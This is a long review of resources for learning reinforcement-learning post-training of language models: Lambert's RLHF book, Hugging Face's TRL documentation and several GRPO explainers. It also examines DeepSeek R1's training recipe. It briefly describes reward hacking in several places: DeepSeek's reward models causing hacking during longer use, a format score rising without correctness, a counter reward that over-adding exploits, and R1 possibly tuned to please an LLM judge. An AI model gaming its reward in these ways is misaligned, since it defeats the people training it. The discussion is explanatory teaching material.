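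The changelog is incomplete. In the version of 25 July 2026, its latest entry is from April and includes a notice to expect fewer content changes. No entry mentions on-policy distillation, yet the September PDF covers it at some length, including a recent form in which several specialised models teach a single student. Learners who rely on a detail should therefore note the PDF's date.

The book's scope is wider partly because post-training has grown. Lambert puts the RL training of DeepSeek's R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By 2026, a single test run in research on scaling RL could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Lambert used to describe post-training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the pretrained model already has. Given this growth, he now expects that view to hold only for lighter training recipes. He still gives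 preference learning the most space because it is better established than RLVR.

### Who can start with it?

Lambert's book is for readers with entry-level experience of language modelling, RL and machine learning, and he calls it "a quick book for reminders and getting started". His course requires less background. In *Q&A 1*, Lambert (2026) aims it at students early in a master's or PhD who know the basics of machine learning and language models. He lists David Silver's 2015 lectures, Berkeley's deep RL course and Sutton and Barto's textbook as related courses, not as requirements. In *Course Prereqs*, an optional refresher lecture, he writes that "No prior reinforcement learning is assumed", though he expects some PyTorch and comfort with losses, gradients and probability.

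A reader with no RL background can follow chapter 3, which explains its terms from the beginning. Chapter 6 is harder. Early in the derivation, Lambert lists six quantities that can multiply the gradient, including the state-action value function and the temporal-difference residual, and then uses the Bellman equation to relate value functions to one another. Anyone who has taken a classical RL course will recognise all of this, but a newcomer gets only about a line on each item. Lambert mentions Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), the usual way to compute PPO's advantages, near the start of the chapter but explains it fully only after the PPO code.

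Manning describes the book as a compact one that concentrates on RLHF "Rather than surveying the vast field of reinforcement learning". This is more accurate than the praise on the same page, which could mislead a beginner about the book's scope. Sebastian Raschka calls it "The definitive reference and encyclopedia for reinforcement learning", and Sergey Levine calls it "The first complete reference on reinforcement learning". These endorsements are advertising, and some come from people close to the project. Two of the endorsers work at Hugging Face, where Lambert used to work, and he thanks a third, Andrew Carr, in his acknowledgements.

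Readers' own writing about the book is more modest. shubhamg's *Notes on RLHF* summarises it chapter by chapter. Cameron Wolfe's overview of RL for language models lists it among the resources that helped him, along with Sutton and Barto and *Spinning Up*. Lambert thanks Wolfe in the book, so Wolfe's judgement isn't fully independent, but it does show an experienced writer using the book alongside classical primers.

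### RL in three pages

Chapter 3 has about three pages of RL without language models. After the thermostat, Lambert turns to CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart on a track has to balance a pole. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is a push to the left or right. The reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on the track. The episode ends when either condition fails.

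Lambert gives the equations for the next state but does not work through an example. Suppose the cart weighs 1 kg, the pole weighs 0.1 kg and is a metre long, each push is 10 newtons, and a step lasts 0.02 seconds. The pole starts upright and at rest, and the policy always pushes right. In these equations, a push changes the pole's speed immediately but its angle only one step later. The tilt is 2 degrees after four pushes, 5 after six and 9.5 after eight, and on the ninth step the pole passes the 12-degree failure limit. Pushing left on the ninth step would not have helped, because earlier pushes caused the failure. Credit assignment is difficult for this reason.

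The book has no CartPole exercise. Lambert moves straight on to how RLHF differs from standard RL and summarises the differences in a six-row table. The first three columns below condense his table, and the last gives exceptions from other chapters of the book.

| Aspect | Standard RL | RLHF | Exception elsewhere in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Starts out random | Starts as a pretrained model | None |
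| Reward | Comes from the environment | Comes from a model of preferences | A program checks the answer (chapter 7) |
| State transition | Follows the environment's dynamics | Typically none | Every token extends the text (chapter 6) |
| Action | A single move | A whole completion | A single token (chapter 6) |
| Reward granularity | Often every step | Usually one score per completion | Separate scores for reasoning steps (chapter 5) |
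| Horizon | Many steps | Often one step | Tool calls and web browsing (chapter 6) |

The table summarises single-turn RLHF well, and three of its six RLHF entries are qualified with "typically", "usually" or "often". A beginner who memorises it without those qualifiers will have trouble three chapters later.

The row on rewards also needs a qualification. Lambert writes that standard RL treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, which the agent's designer cannot change. That is true of the formal model, but people also write the reward functions for games and robots, and they could choose them badly before language models existed. Even for the thermostat, somebody had to decide whether to give the reward within two degrees of the target or within one.

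### Are there state transitions or not?

In chapter 3, Lambert writes "No state transitions exist" about RLHF. But in chapter 6, he simplifies the Bellman equation for language models because their transitions are deterministic, and describes a value network that makes a prediction at every token. Predicting a value at each token makes sense only if generating text involves moving through a series of states. A careful beginner could easily conclude that one of the chapters is wrong.

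The accounts in chapters 3 and 6 are both right, because they use "state" for different things. Chapter 3 uses the bandit framing, in which the state is the prompt. Chapter 6's token-level account defines the state as the text so far, so it changes with every token. Lambert explains the two views in a short passage on "MDP vs. Bandit Framing", but it comes late in chapter 6, inside a discussion of how to average losses over tokens.

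An example with invented numbers shows how the views fit together. Suppose a model solves a maths problem 25% of the time. Half of its attempts begin by setting up an equation, and 40% of those succeed, while the other half begin with a guess, and 10% succeed. The value is 0.25 at the prompt, 0.40 after an equation and 0.10 after a guess. In one attempt, the model sets up an equation, makes an arithmetic mistake and gets a reward of 0.

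- **Whole completion as the action:** the advantage is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training makes every token less likely, including those of the sensible opening.
- **Token by token:** the opening raised the value from 0.25 to 0.40, so its credit is +0.15. The rest of the answer took the value from 0.40 to 0, so its credit is −0.40.

The two credits add up to −0.25, so both views give the attempt the same total credit, but they assign the blame to different parts of it.

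Each of these changes in value is a temporal-difference residual. GAE, which PPO normally uses, credits a token with its own residual plus all the later ones, each multiplied by λ once for every token of distance. If the opening and the rest of the answer each count as one step, the opening gets +0.15 with λ = 0 and −0.25 with λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, which Lambert gives as a common default, a residual 100 tokens later is reduced to 0.6% of its size. In a long answer, an early token's credit therefore depends mostly on how the value network's predictions change soon after it, which a beginner cannot make sense of if they have only learned that RLHF has no transitions.

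GRPO's formula combines the token-level and completion-level views. In the version Lambert gives in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, the probability ratio differs for each token, but every token in a completion has the same advantage. Chapter 6 is easiest to follow if the reader checks whether each quantity belongs to a token or to a completion.

### Reversing words

Lambert ends chapter 6 with experiments that by default train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to spell words backwards. The words come from reasoning-gym, a library that generates puzzles with checkable answers. The task is harder than it looks because language models process text in chunks, not letter by letter. Lambert chose it because it is easy to see failures and partial progress, such as when a model reverses "apple" as "elpa".

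The first run uses GRPO, and Lambert recommends tracking the scores for correctness and format. The first thing to check is whether each group of answers includes both correct and incorrect ones, because the model learns almost nothing from a group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

The GRPO loss is a poor guide to progress. On the first step after sampling, the probability ratios are all 1 and the advantages in each group add up to zero. Apart from the KL penalty, the standard loss is therefore zero however much the model still has to learn, but its gradient is not zero, so the model still changes. The equations imply this, but few readers will notice until they see a flat loss next to a rising correctness score. Someone who has only trained models on fixed answers, where a falling loss means progress, might well stop the run.

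The second experiment repeats the task with REINFORCE and RLOO under matched settings, and the learner compares how fast correctness rises and how noisy the training is. REINFORCE uses single samples here, while RLOO and GRPO compare each answer with others to the same prompt, so the experiment shows what difference that comparison makes in practice. The learner would need to repeat each run several times to judge which algorithm is best, because runs that differ only in their random seed can also give different results.

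In the third experiment, the learner changes the number of answers per prompt, the sampling temperature, the size of the dataset and the weight of the format score. At a very low temperature, the answers become nearly identical and the contrast between them disappears, while at a very high temperature, too many are malformed. When the learner increases the format weight, the format score may climb while correctness stays flat, which means the model is earning the easy part of the reward without learning to reverse words. Lambert presents these sweeps as the simplest way to see why people developing RLVR recipes put so much effort into sampling settings before they change the optimizer.

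All of these experiments are single-turn tasks, so a learner can finish them without training a model whose actions change the situation it faces next, as each push of the cart does in CartPole.

### How accurate is it?

The central derivation in chapter 6 is sound. Most of the mistakes are in the explanations around the formulas, including the wrong claim about how Dr. GRPO scales the advantage.

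When a token with a negative advantage has already become much more likely, the larger of PPO's two losses is the unclipped one, which gives the larger policy update. Lambert explains this correctly in his case-by-case account of PPO, but later in the chapter, after the PPO code, he says that taking the larger loss selects the smaller update.

In the section on GRPO, Lambert correctly says that groups with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong have low variation. A few sentences later, he calls prompts with only a few correct answers "high-variance", although variance is highest when right and wrong answers are evenly split. A reader who works through an example will catch both slips.

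Readers need some classical RL to catch the next error. Lambert correctly notes that advantage estimates that look only a few steps ahead have less variance and more bias, but he attributes the bias to overfitting on individual trajectories. The bias actually comes from relying on the value network's predictions, which may be wrong. Suppose the network in the maths example valued the equation at 0.20 when the true figure is 0.40. The opening's credit would then be 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 instead of +0.15, and averaging over more attempts would not correct the error.

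Lambert also writes that the Tülu 3 team used RL only on maths prompts, about 10,000 of them, and that the model kept its broad abilities. But according to his own Tülu 3 report, the training set was about three times as large and was not limited to maths. This weakens the example as evidence that RL on a narrow set of prompts leaves a model's other skills intact.

The book's clearest factual error is the claim that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used Deep Q-Networks (DQN). Lambert makes this claim at the start of chapter 6, where he contrasts policy-gradient methods, which learn from recent samples, with algorithms such as DQN that keep old experience in a replay buffer. DQN is the method DeepMind's agents used to learn to play video games, as Lambert himself writes in chapter 2. According to DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature*, AlphaGo's policy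 network first learned to imitate human players and then improved through policy gradients in games against itself. A second network learned to estimate the winner from a given position, and a tree search used both networks to choose moves.

AlphaGo therefore belongs on the policy-gradient side of the comparison. It would have made a good example for the chapter, because it was trained first by imitation and then with policy gradients, the same order as InstructGPT. Sutton and Barto discuss AlphaGo in the second edition of their textbook, and David Silver, whose lectures Lambert recommends, led the project. Readers who know those sources are likely to notice the mistake, while those who learn RL only from language-model primers probably won't, though it won't harm their training code.

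Lambert does respond to corrections. A slide on distillation in one of the later lectures left a probability out of a formula, and after a viewer pointed this out, he published the correction in *Q&A 2*. The AlphaGo sentence was still in the PDF of 11 September 2026, two months after the print edition came out.

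## What can a learner get from the TRL documentation and tutorials?

TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning) is a free Python library for training language models after pretraining. Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing open models, maintains it. A reader who has followed Lambert's derivations can run the same algorithms with TRL in a few lines of code. Running them doesn't require knowing the derivations, which makes the library convenient but limits what anyone learns just by using it.

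According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the post that announced the first stable version on 31 March, people download TRL 3 million times a month. The library implements more than 75 training methods, and other fine-tuning tools such as Unsloth and Axolotl build on it.

### What the documentation contains

For each method, TRL has a trainer, a Python class that takes a model, a dataset and some settings and runs the whole training loop. Hugging Face's *TRL*, the front page of the documentation, lists these trainers by type, and each has its own page. The documentation also has conceptual guides on dataset formats, common questions and logs, and how-to guides on saving memory and using several GPUs. Hugging Face's *Examples* indexes more than 40 projects, including ones on school maths, Sudoku and Wordle. Several come as notebooks that run on the free tier of Colab, Google's online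 service for running Python.

The TRL documentation is not an introduction to RL. The GRPO page opens with the abstract of *DeepSeekMath* and soon uses "reference policy" and "KL divergence" without defining them. Hugging Face refers readers who want lessons to its smol course, which teaches post-training with TRL and other libraries. Its LLM Course also uses TRL, in a chapter on reproducing DeepSeek-R1. Both courses involve training models in Python, so a learner should be comfortable with Python and know roughly how a language model generates text.

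Hugging Face's *Paper Index* pairs research papers with the TRL settings meant to reproduce them, often with a comment naming the section a number comes from. It shows how a formula becomes a configuration, but learners should check the settings against the paper. *DeepSeekMath* gives its hyperparameters, including β = 0.04 and groups of 64, but a comment in its entry says it doesn't and substitutes those of R1. The Dr. GRPO entry selects the loss that divides by a constant but leaves reward scaling at its default, so a learner who copies it will still divide by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO was designed to avoid. The DAPO entry does warn that TRL doesn't support dynamic sampling, the step that replaces groups with no signal.

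### The GRPO example

The main example in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* trains Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, on DeepMath-103K, a set of roughly 100,000 maths problems. These details come from the development version of the page at the time of release v1.6, and TRL has since reached v1.10.

The script has six statements. Three import code and one loads the problems. Another creates a `GRPOTrainer` from the model's name, the dataset and a ready-made reward function, `accuracy_reward`, which checks whether answers are correct. The last is `trainer.train()`.

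Hugging Face writes, "Distributed across 8 GPUs, the training takes approximately 1 day", but does not name the type of GPU. The same sentence appears in two older editions of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, v0.14 and v0.22.1, although their examples use different datasets and an older model. The figure is therefore best treated as a rough guide. By default, the trainer goes through the data three times and samples eight answers per problem, or about 2.5 million answers in total. A learner can stop much earlier by setting `max_steps`.

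### What happens inside `train()`

With the default settings, one training step goes as follows.

1. The trainer takes a batch of questions and samples eight answers to each, cutting off any answer at 256 tokens.
2. It passes the answers to the reward function, which returns one number for each.
3. It turns each group's rewards into advantages with GRPO's formula.
4. It skips the KL penalty, because β is zero, and never loads the reference model.
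5. It computes the probability of every token in the answers, weights the tokens by their advantages, averages over all tokens in the batch, and updates the model.

The learner may write the reward function in step 2 but does not see the rest of the process. TRL prints sample answers only if the learner turns on `log_completions`, and its standard metrics do not include the advantages or the probabilities of individual tokens.

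Hugging Face's explanation does not quite match these steps. Hugging Face describes GRPO as maximising the advantage of the completions while keeping the model close to the reference policy. But the advantages in a group always average zero, so training cannot raise them. It raises the reward instead. And when β is zero, which is the default, no term in the loss keeps the model near the reference. Hugging Face mentions this default only further down the page.

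A learner who runs the example on a single GPU trains on only one question per step, because the default batch is eight answers per GPU and each question gets eight answers. With eight GPUs, a step covers eight questions. If all eight answers to the single question get the same reward, as often happens with a hard question, the step has no gradient. Setting `gradient_accumulation_steps` to 16 bases each update on 16 questions, which practically removes the problem but requires 16 times as much text per update.

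Learners who want faster generation can switch on vLLM, a separate program for running language models. TRL then corrects for the small differences between vLLM's probabilities and its own. By default (`sequence_mask`), it discards a whole answer if the ratio between the two probabilities is above 3, although the main text of the GRPO page says that it truncates large ratios.

### Reading the logs

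The GRPO page defines 21 metrics, but seven are enough for a first run. The warning signs in the last column are rules of thumb.

| Log entry | What it measures | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| `reward` | Average total reward | Flat from the start, or rising while the answers get worse |
| `frac_reward_zero_std` | Share of answers in groups where every reward is the same | Close to 1 |
| `kl` | Drift from the reference model | Climbs steeply while the reward stays flat |
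| `clip_ratio/region_mean` | Share of tokens whose probability ratio PPO-style clipping affects | Large, which suggests the updates are too big |
| `completions/mean_length` | Average answer length in tokens | Climbs steadily towards the limit |
| `completions/clipped_ratio` | Share of answers cut off at the limit | High or rising |
| `entropy` | How uncertain the model is about each next token | Falls towards zero, so the answers become nearly identical |

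Two of these metrics are uninformative with the default settings. TRL logs `kl` only when β is above zero, and the clipping share stays at zero because the trainer updates the model only once per batch. To practise reading them, a learner can set `beta` to 0.001 and `num_iterations` to 2. The two metrics with "clip" in their names are also easy to confuse, since one is about clipped probability ratios and the other is about answers cut off at the length limit.

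The length entries matter in the maths example because 256 tokens is short for a worked solution. An answer cut off before its result normally gets no reward, and by default TRL still trains on it as a wrong answer. If the reward is flat and most answers hit the limit, the learner should raise `max_completion_length` before suspecting the algorithm.

The logged metric `reward_std` no longer measures the spread of rewards within a group. In v0.14 it was the average standard deviation within groups, but it now covers the whole batch. If a batch has eight questions, and the model gets all its answers right on four and all wrong on the other four, `reward_std` is 0.5, the highest possible value for rewards of 0 and 1, even though no group has any signal. `frac_reward_zero_std` would be 1, showing that the rewards within every group are identical.

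Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* gives more advice on debugging. The ratio between the new and old probabilities should stay around 1.0, and values such as 2.0 or 0.1 mean that the updates are too drastic. The total reward "should keep going up" if training works as intended, but this is a weak test because the reward also goes up during over-optimization. Reading the answers is a better check, because it can reveal omissions that no curve would show. For example, the page prints two summaries of Reddit posts with their scores. One of them, with a score of 3.9, describes somebody desperate to get over their feelings for a friend but leaves out the writer's girlfriend of five years, who is the reason the feelings are a problem.

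In its v1.0 post, Hugging Face writes that "Training is still too often driven by vibes" and sets out a plan for automatic warnings. In one sample warning, the spread of rewards within groups is 0.01 and the advantage signal "has collapsed". That diagnosis is right if most groups have no spread at all, but wrong if every group has a little. For example, when one answer in eight earns an extra 0.03, the spread is 0.01, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this small bonus into a large advantage, so the signal is strong but rewards something trivial.

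### Mistakes in the example reward functions

Hugging Face's sample reward functions are only a few lines long, and several don't do what their descriptions promise.

The example in v0.14 was supposed to favour answers close to 20 characters long, but its reward, `abs(20 - len(completion))`, was the distance from 20, so an answer of exactly 20 characters earned 0 and one of 220 earned 200. The reward curve could look excellent while the answers grew towards the length limit. By v0.22, Hugging Face had replaced this function with another toy reward.

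Two other faulty functions were in v0.14 and are still on the newer page:

- The format check looks for reasoning and an answer between designated tags. Its search pattern does not match line breaks, so any answer whose reasoning runs over more than one line scores 0.
- The correctness check reads the text from `\boxed{` to the first closing brace. From `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` it extracts `\frac{1`, and a correct answer of one half scores 0.

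A later example combines a reward for maths with one for programming. The dataset labels its programming problems "code", but the programming reward function checks for "coding", so it never scores any of them. The page's example of training with tools asks the model to increase a counter by a given number, then uses the counter's final value as the reward. A model that adds 100 when asked to add 1 therefore gets a higher reward than one that follows the instruction, though Hugging Face labels this reward a dummy.

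Finding these mistakes is probably better practice for a safety learner than running the scripts. Hugging Face tests the format and correctness checks on two answers each, and the tests pass because the answers are short and simple. A few awkward test cases, such as a fraction or an answer with a line break, would have exposed both mistakes before training.

### How quickly the documentation ages

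The v0.14 page dates from early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. The table compares it with the page as of v1.6, in 2026.

| | v0.14 | Development version at v1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Default loss | Averages over each answer, then over the group | Averages over all tokens in the batch (`dapo`) |
| Choice of losses | One | Eight |
| KL coefficient β | 0.04 | 0 |
| Division by standard deviation | Always, within the group | Within the group, across the batch, or none |
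| Default batch on one GPU | Eight questions per update | One question per update |
| Sampling temperature | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Documented GRPO settings | 13 | More than 60 |
| Logged metrics | 5 | 21 |

The new default loss, `dapo`, gives every token in a batch the same weight, regardless of the length of the answer it belongs to. Hugging Face made this change, and set β to zero, by v0.22.1. It cites the paper by Liu and colleagues on length bias to support the loss, and several studies that trained without a KL penalty to support the β setting. The current page describes `dapo` inconsistently. The list of settings presents it as a way to eliminate length bias, but the section on losses explains that it only reduces the bias.

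The batch row shows how an old tutorial can mislead without causing an error. In v0.14, `per_device_train_batch_size` counted questions, but now it counts answers. A value of 8 in a tutorial from early 2025 means 64 answers per GPU in the old version and 8 in the new one. Learners can avoid this problem by installing the TRL version the tutorial was written for or checking every setting against the current page.

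The name `dapo` is a trap too. Choosing it gives the learner only one of DAPO's five components.

### What TRL v1 made stable

Version 1.0 divided the library into two parts, and the stable part includes the trainers for supervised fine-tuning, reward models, DPO, RLOO and GRPO. Hugging Face's *TRL*, the project's page on the Python package index, now also lists a stable trainer for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. These trainers follow semantic versioning, a convention under which only a new major version may break existing code.

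PPO is in the experimental part of TRL, along with KTO, ORPO and several other methods. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental*, the maintainers may change or remove anything there in any release without notice, and may leave bugs unfixed. PPO used to be central to the library. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, from the v0.1.1 documentation, presents a PPO implementation modelled on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

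Hugging Face decides which methods become stable by weighing the effort of maintaining each one against how many people use it. The v1.0 post gives no separate reason for PPO's status, but it describes how the field moved from PPO to DPO and then to GRPO, and argues that strong assumptions in it "have a short half-life". Maintenance effort probably counts against PPO too. The maintainers keep the code for RLOO and GRPO almost identical line by line, which makes both easier to maintain, while PPO needs a value network that neither has.

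PPO's value network is the main reason for a learner to run it. It makes PPO the closest of TRL's RL methods to a classical RL course, because the log includes a value loss, which shows how far the network's predictions are from the rewards. The PPO page also reports a test with a one-billion-parameter model, in which GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the model before RL. A learner can still reproduce that experiment, but should note the TRL version and expect to fix things.

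The duplicated code is good for teaching because a learner can open the RLOO and GRPO trainers side by side, and most of the differences between the files will come from the algorithms.

### What a run costs on one GPU

Running the full example on eight GPUs for a day takes 192 GPU-hours, which would cost about $380 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. A single GPU of the same type would take at least eight days. A short run of 300 updates with 64 answers each would take about an hour and a half on one GPU and cost about $3, if Hugging Face's one-day figure is roughly right.

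Memory is often the tighter limit. Training with AdamW, TRL's default optimizer, requires storing four numbers per parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes each, a model with half a billion parameters takes 8 GB before the GPU processes any text, and one with seven billion takes 112 GB. A KL penalty adds a frozen copy of the model, which takes another 2 GB for the smaller one. PPO with four networks of that smaller size needs about 20 GB, because it trains two and keeps two frozen.

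The free Colab notebooks get around this with QLoRA, which compresses the original weights to four bits each and trains only a small set of added weights. Hugging Face warns that one notebook, which trains a model to query a database, runs out of memory on free Colab. A learner with no budget can still try GRPO on a small model, but can't expect the results to carry over to large ones.

Hugging Face's *Quickstart* invites users to "Skip the code entirely" and train from the command line. That is the wrong choice for someone who wants to understand RL, because it removes the only part they would otherwise write themselves. A better first exercise is to write a reward function that prints the eight rewards it returns for a question, work out the advantages by hand, and predict which answers will become more likely. The default batch on a single GPU makes this easier because each call to the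 function receives exactly one group.

In the Wordle, Sudoku and 2048 example projects, the model makes a move, sees the result and moves again, so a learner can watch a language model respond to changes in state. But TRL's reward functions return one number per game, and GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model produced in that game. A learner can see that the model won at 2048 more often after training, but not which moves the training gave credit for.

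## How reliable are the explainers on GRPO and verifiable rewards?

Most newcomers first read about GRPO in an essay, a book chapter or a set of lecture notes. These explainers usually get the algorithm right. They are less reliable about how DeepSeek used it, and least reliable about what the results prove.

### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek published its first preprint on R1 in January 2025. The *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), followed in September with a long supplement. DeepSeek let outside scientists examine the models for that version, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The first preprint gives R1-Zero's final score on AIME 2024 as 71.0%, while the *Nature* version and the revised preprint of January 2026 give 77.9%. Two explainers can therefore give different scores even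 if both copied their sources correctly.

According to the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, each step of the R1-Zero run used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The reward weighted correctness and format equally. When the team took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME question, accuracy rose to 86.7%.

Some of the settings differ from the GRPO that most explainers teach. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained, so the KL penalty limited how fast the model drifted but not how far it ended up from its starting point. For R1's first round of RL, the team also set the clip's ε to 10, where tutorials normally use 0.2. This let a token's probability rise to eleven times its old value before the clip took effect. The team found that lower values cut off the gradient for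 too many tokens.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages.

1. **Cold start.** The team fine-tuned the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of worked solutions. Many began as correct R1-Zero answers, which annotators and another model rewrote in a conversational first-person style.
2. **Reasoning RL.** GRPO trained this model with rule-based rewards and an extra reward for keeping to one language.
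3. **Second fine-tuning.** The stage 2 model wrote many answers and the team kept the correct ones. With these 600,000 or so examples, plus about 200,000 on writing, translation and other tasks, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh.
4. **General RL.** Another 1,700 steps combined rule-based rewards with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward models came in only for the last 400 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

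| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
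| Arena-Hard (general helpfulness) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1 is the better assistant, but R1-Zero still beats it on CNMO and GPQA. R1's scores on Arena-Hard jumped in the last stage, but a language model judges that test, and DeepSeek had labelled the training data for its helpfulness reward model by asking DeepSeek-V3 to compare answers in Arena-Hard's prompt format. Part of the gain may come from training R1 to produce answers that this kind of judge rates highly.

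The "aha moment" is a passage from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model interrupts itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. Nearly every account of R1 repeats the line, but few discuss the algebra around it. The steps printed before the interruption are correct, and the new attempt begins by squaring both sides, as before. The excerpt stops before any answer, so it shows the model rechecking its work but not that the recheck helped.

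### Five explainers compared

Patel's from-scratch paper is the most mathematical of the five explainers compared here, and PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025), originally written for Meta's infrastructure team, is the least. Cameron Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* (2025) is a long newsletter essay. *RL from Verifiable Rewards* is chapter 11 of a set of university lecture notes. *Training reasoning models with reinforcement learning* is the publisher Manning's outline of the GRPO chapter in Sebastian Raschka's book *Build a Reasoning Model (From Scratch)*.

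| Explainer | What it assumes | What it derives or explains | What the reader can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Little beyond how a model predicts text | Supervised fine-tuning, REINFORCE, TRPO, PPO, GRPO and DPO, step by step | Formulas to work through by hand |
| PyTorch | Engineering skill, but no expertise in language models | The idea of RL in plain words, with PPO's mathematics in an appendix | An outline of a training loop |
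| Wolfe | Policy gradients and RL terms | How GRPO differs from PPO, and how DeepSeek used it | The GRPO loss in pseudocode |
| *RL from Verifiable Rewards* | The course's earlier chapters, including one on RLHF | GRPO from the policy gradient, and its biases | Nothing (equations only) |
| Manning (Raschka's chapter) | PyTorch and code from earlier chapters | Each stage of GRPO, from sampling to the loss | A complete training program |

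Patel avoids detours into the wider RL literature, arguing that its notation, borrowed from control theory and game theory, obscures what happens in a language model. The paper is therefore a good second source for anyone stuck on a formula in Lambert's book, but a reader who wants the general theory has to look elsewhere.

The PyTorch primer is good on the practical side of RL. It explains that sampling answers is so much slower than training on fixed text because the model has to produce them one token at a time. The policy gradient formula is exact, and only the sampling adds noise, but the primer calls the policy gradient "a very crude approximation" that trainers are forced to use because they cannot differentiate the reward. The sample training loop also splits the data into batches but then mistakenly computes the loss on all of the data every time.

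Wolfe's essay makes a poor first text because it skips policy gradients and refers readers to his earlier articles. He is careful on points that others confuse, explaining, for example, that GRPO removes the value network but does not by itself remove the reward model, which DeepSeek still used when it introduced the algorithm. Learners who copy his pseudocode, which he adapted from Lambert's book, should know that it has two problems.

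The first is a mismatch in array shapes. The code arranges the rewards in a table with one row per prompt, then subtracts a flat list of the prompts' means. PyTorch lines that list up with the columns instead of the rows. The program stops with an error if there are four prompts with eight answers each, but with eight prompts it runs and subtracts the wrong means, so the third answer to every prompt is compared with the third prompt's mean. Adding `keepdim=True` where the code computes the mean and standard deviation fixes the problem.

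The second problem is that the KL penalty hardly does anything. The code offers two estimates of the KL divergence and puts the simpler one, log π − log π_ref, into the loss. The reference model's part is a constant, so the gradient is just ∇log π, which averages zero for the same reason that a baseline is harmless. The other estimate, which DeepSeek used, does have an effect. Take the earlier toy policy, which answers correctly with probability 0.25, and suppose the reference model's probability is 0.5. The average gradient is then

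0.25 × (1 − 0.5/0.25) × 0.75 + 0.75 × (1 − 0.5/0.75) × (−0.25) = −0.25

and a step against this gradient moves the policy back towards 0.5. (Averaging over answers of different lengths complicates the result for the simple estimate slightly, but doesn't turn it into a proper penalty.) The simple estimate works when a trainer subtracts it from the reward, as PPO does. A learner who moves it into the loss has a KL setting that looks active and does almost nothing.

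*RL from Verifiable Rewards* has the shortest route from the policy gradient to GRPO. It also gives the most useful advice in any of the five, which is to compare RL with best-of-N sampling (drawing N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one) using the same amount of compute. Several details are wrong, though. The formula for GRPO's loss measures the KL penalty against the model from just before the update instead of the reference model. The notes describe R1-Zero's format reward as small, when it had the same weight as correctness. They also credit Dr. GRPO to Meng and others instead of Liu and colleagues.

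Raschka's chapter is the best choice for someone who learns by building. The reader samples answers, checks them, computes advantages and updates the model in an ordinary training loop. This version has no KL term, and the steps Manning lists also include no probability ratio or PPO-style clip. The loss uses the summed log-probability of each answer without dividing by its length. The method is in effect REINFORCE with GRPO's advantages. This is sound for one update per batch and easier to understand than the full formula, but a reader who then opens TRL will find settings that the chapter's code doesn't use.

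The explainers disagree most about R1's recipe. The notes put both rounds of RL before the second fine-tuning, which came between them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) has the order right but applies the second fine-tuning to the stage 2 model, and Wolfe also describes fine-tuning R1 further. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team restarted from DeepSeek-V3-Base for this step. The first round of RL therefore influenced the final R1 only through the answers the stage 2 model wrote, which makes the third stage closer to distillation than to continued training. Wolfe also says the reward models learned from human preference pairs, but for helpfulness, DeepSeek-V3 chose the better answer in all 66,000 pairs.

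### Does self-correction come from RL alone?

Wolfe writes that a large reasoning model's complex reasoning behaviour "naturally emerges from large-scale RL training". Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) is more careful and attributes the claim to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's evidence is a count of ten reflective words, such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake", which rose five- to sevenfold during R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

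The count is weaker evidence than it looks. The list includes "but" and "however", which any longer text will contain more of, and *RL from Verifiable Rewards* reports that R1-Zero's answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to more than 10,000. If DeepSeek counted words per answer, reflective words became rarer per thousand tokens. The surge in "wait" may also be partly due to a higher limit on answer length. It came at about step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to this change.

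Liu and colleagues tested the claim by sampling answers from models before any RL training. Nearly all the base models they tried already showed some self-reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero. They also found that R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were not reliably more accurate than those without.

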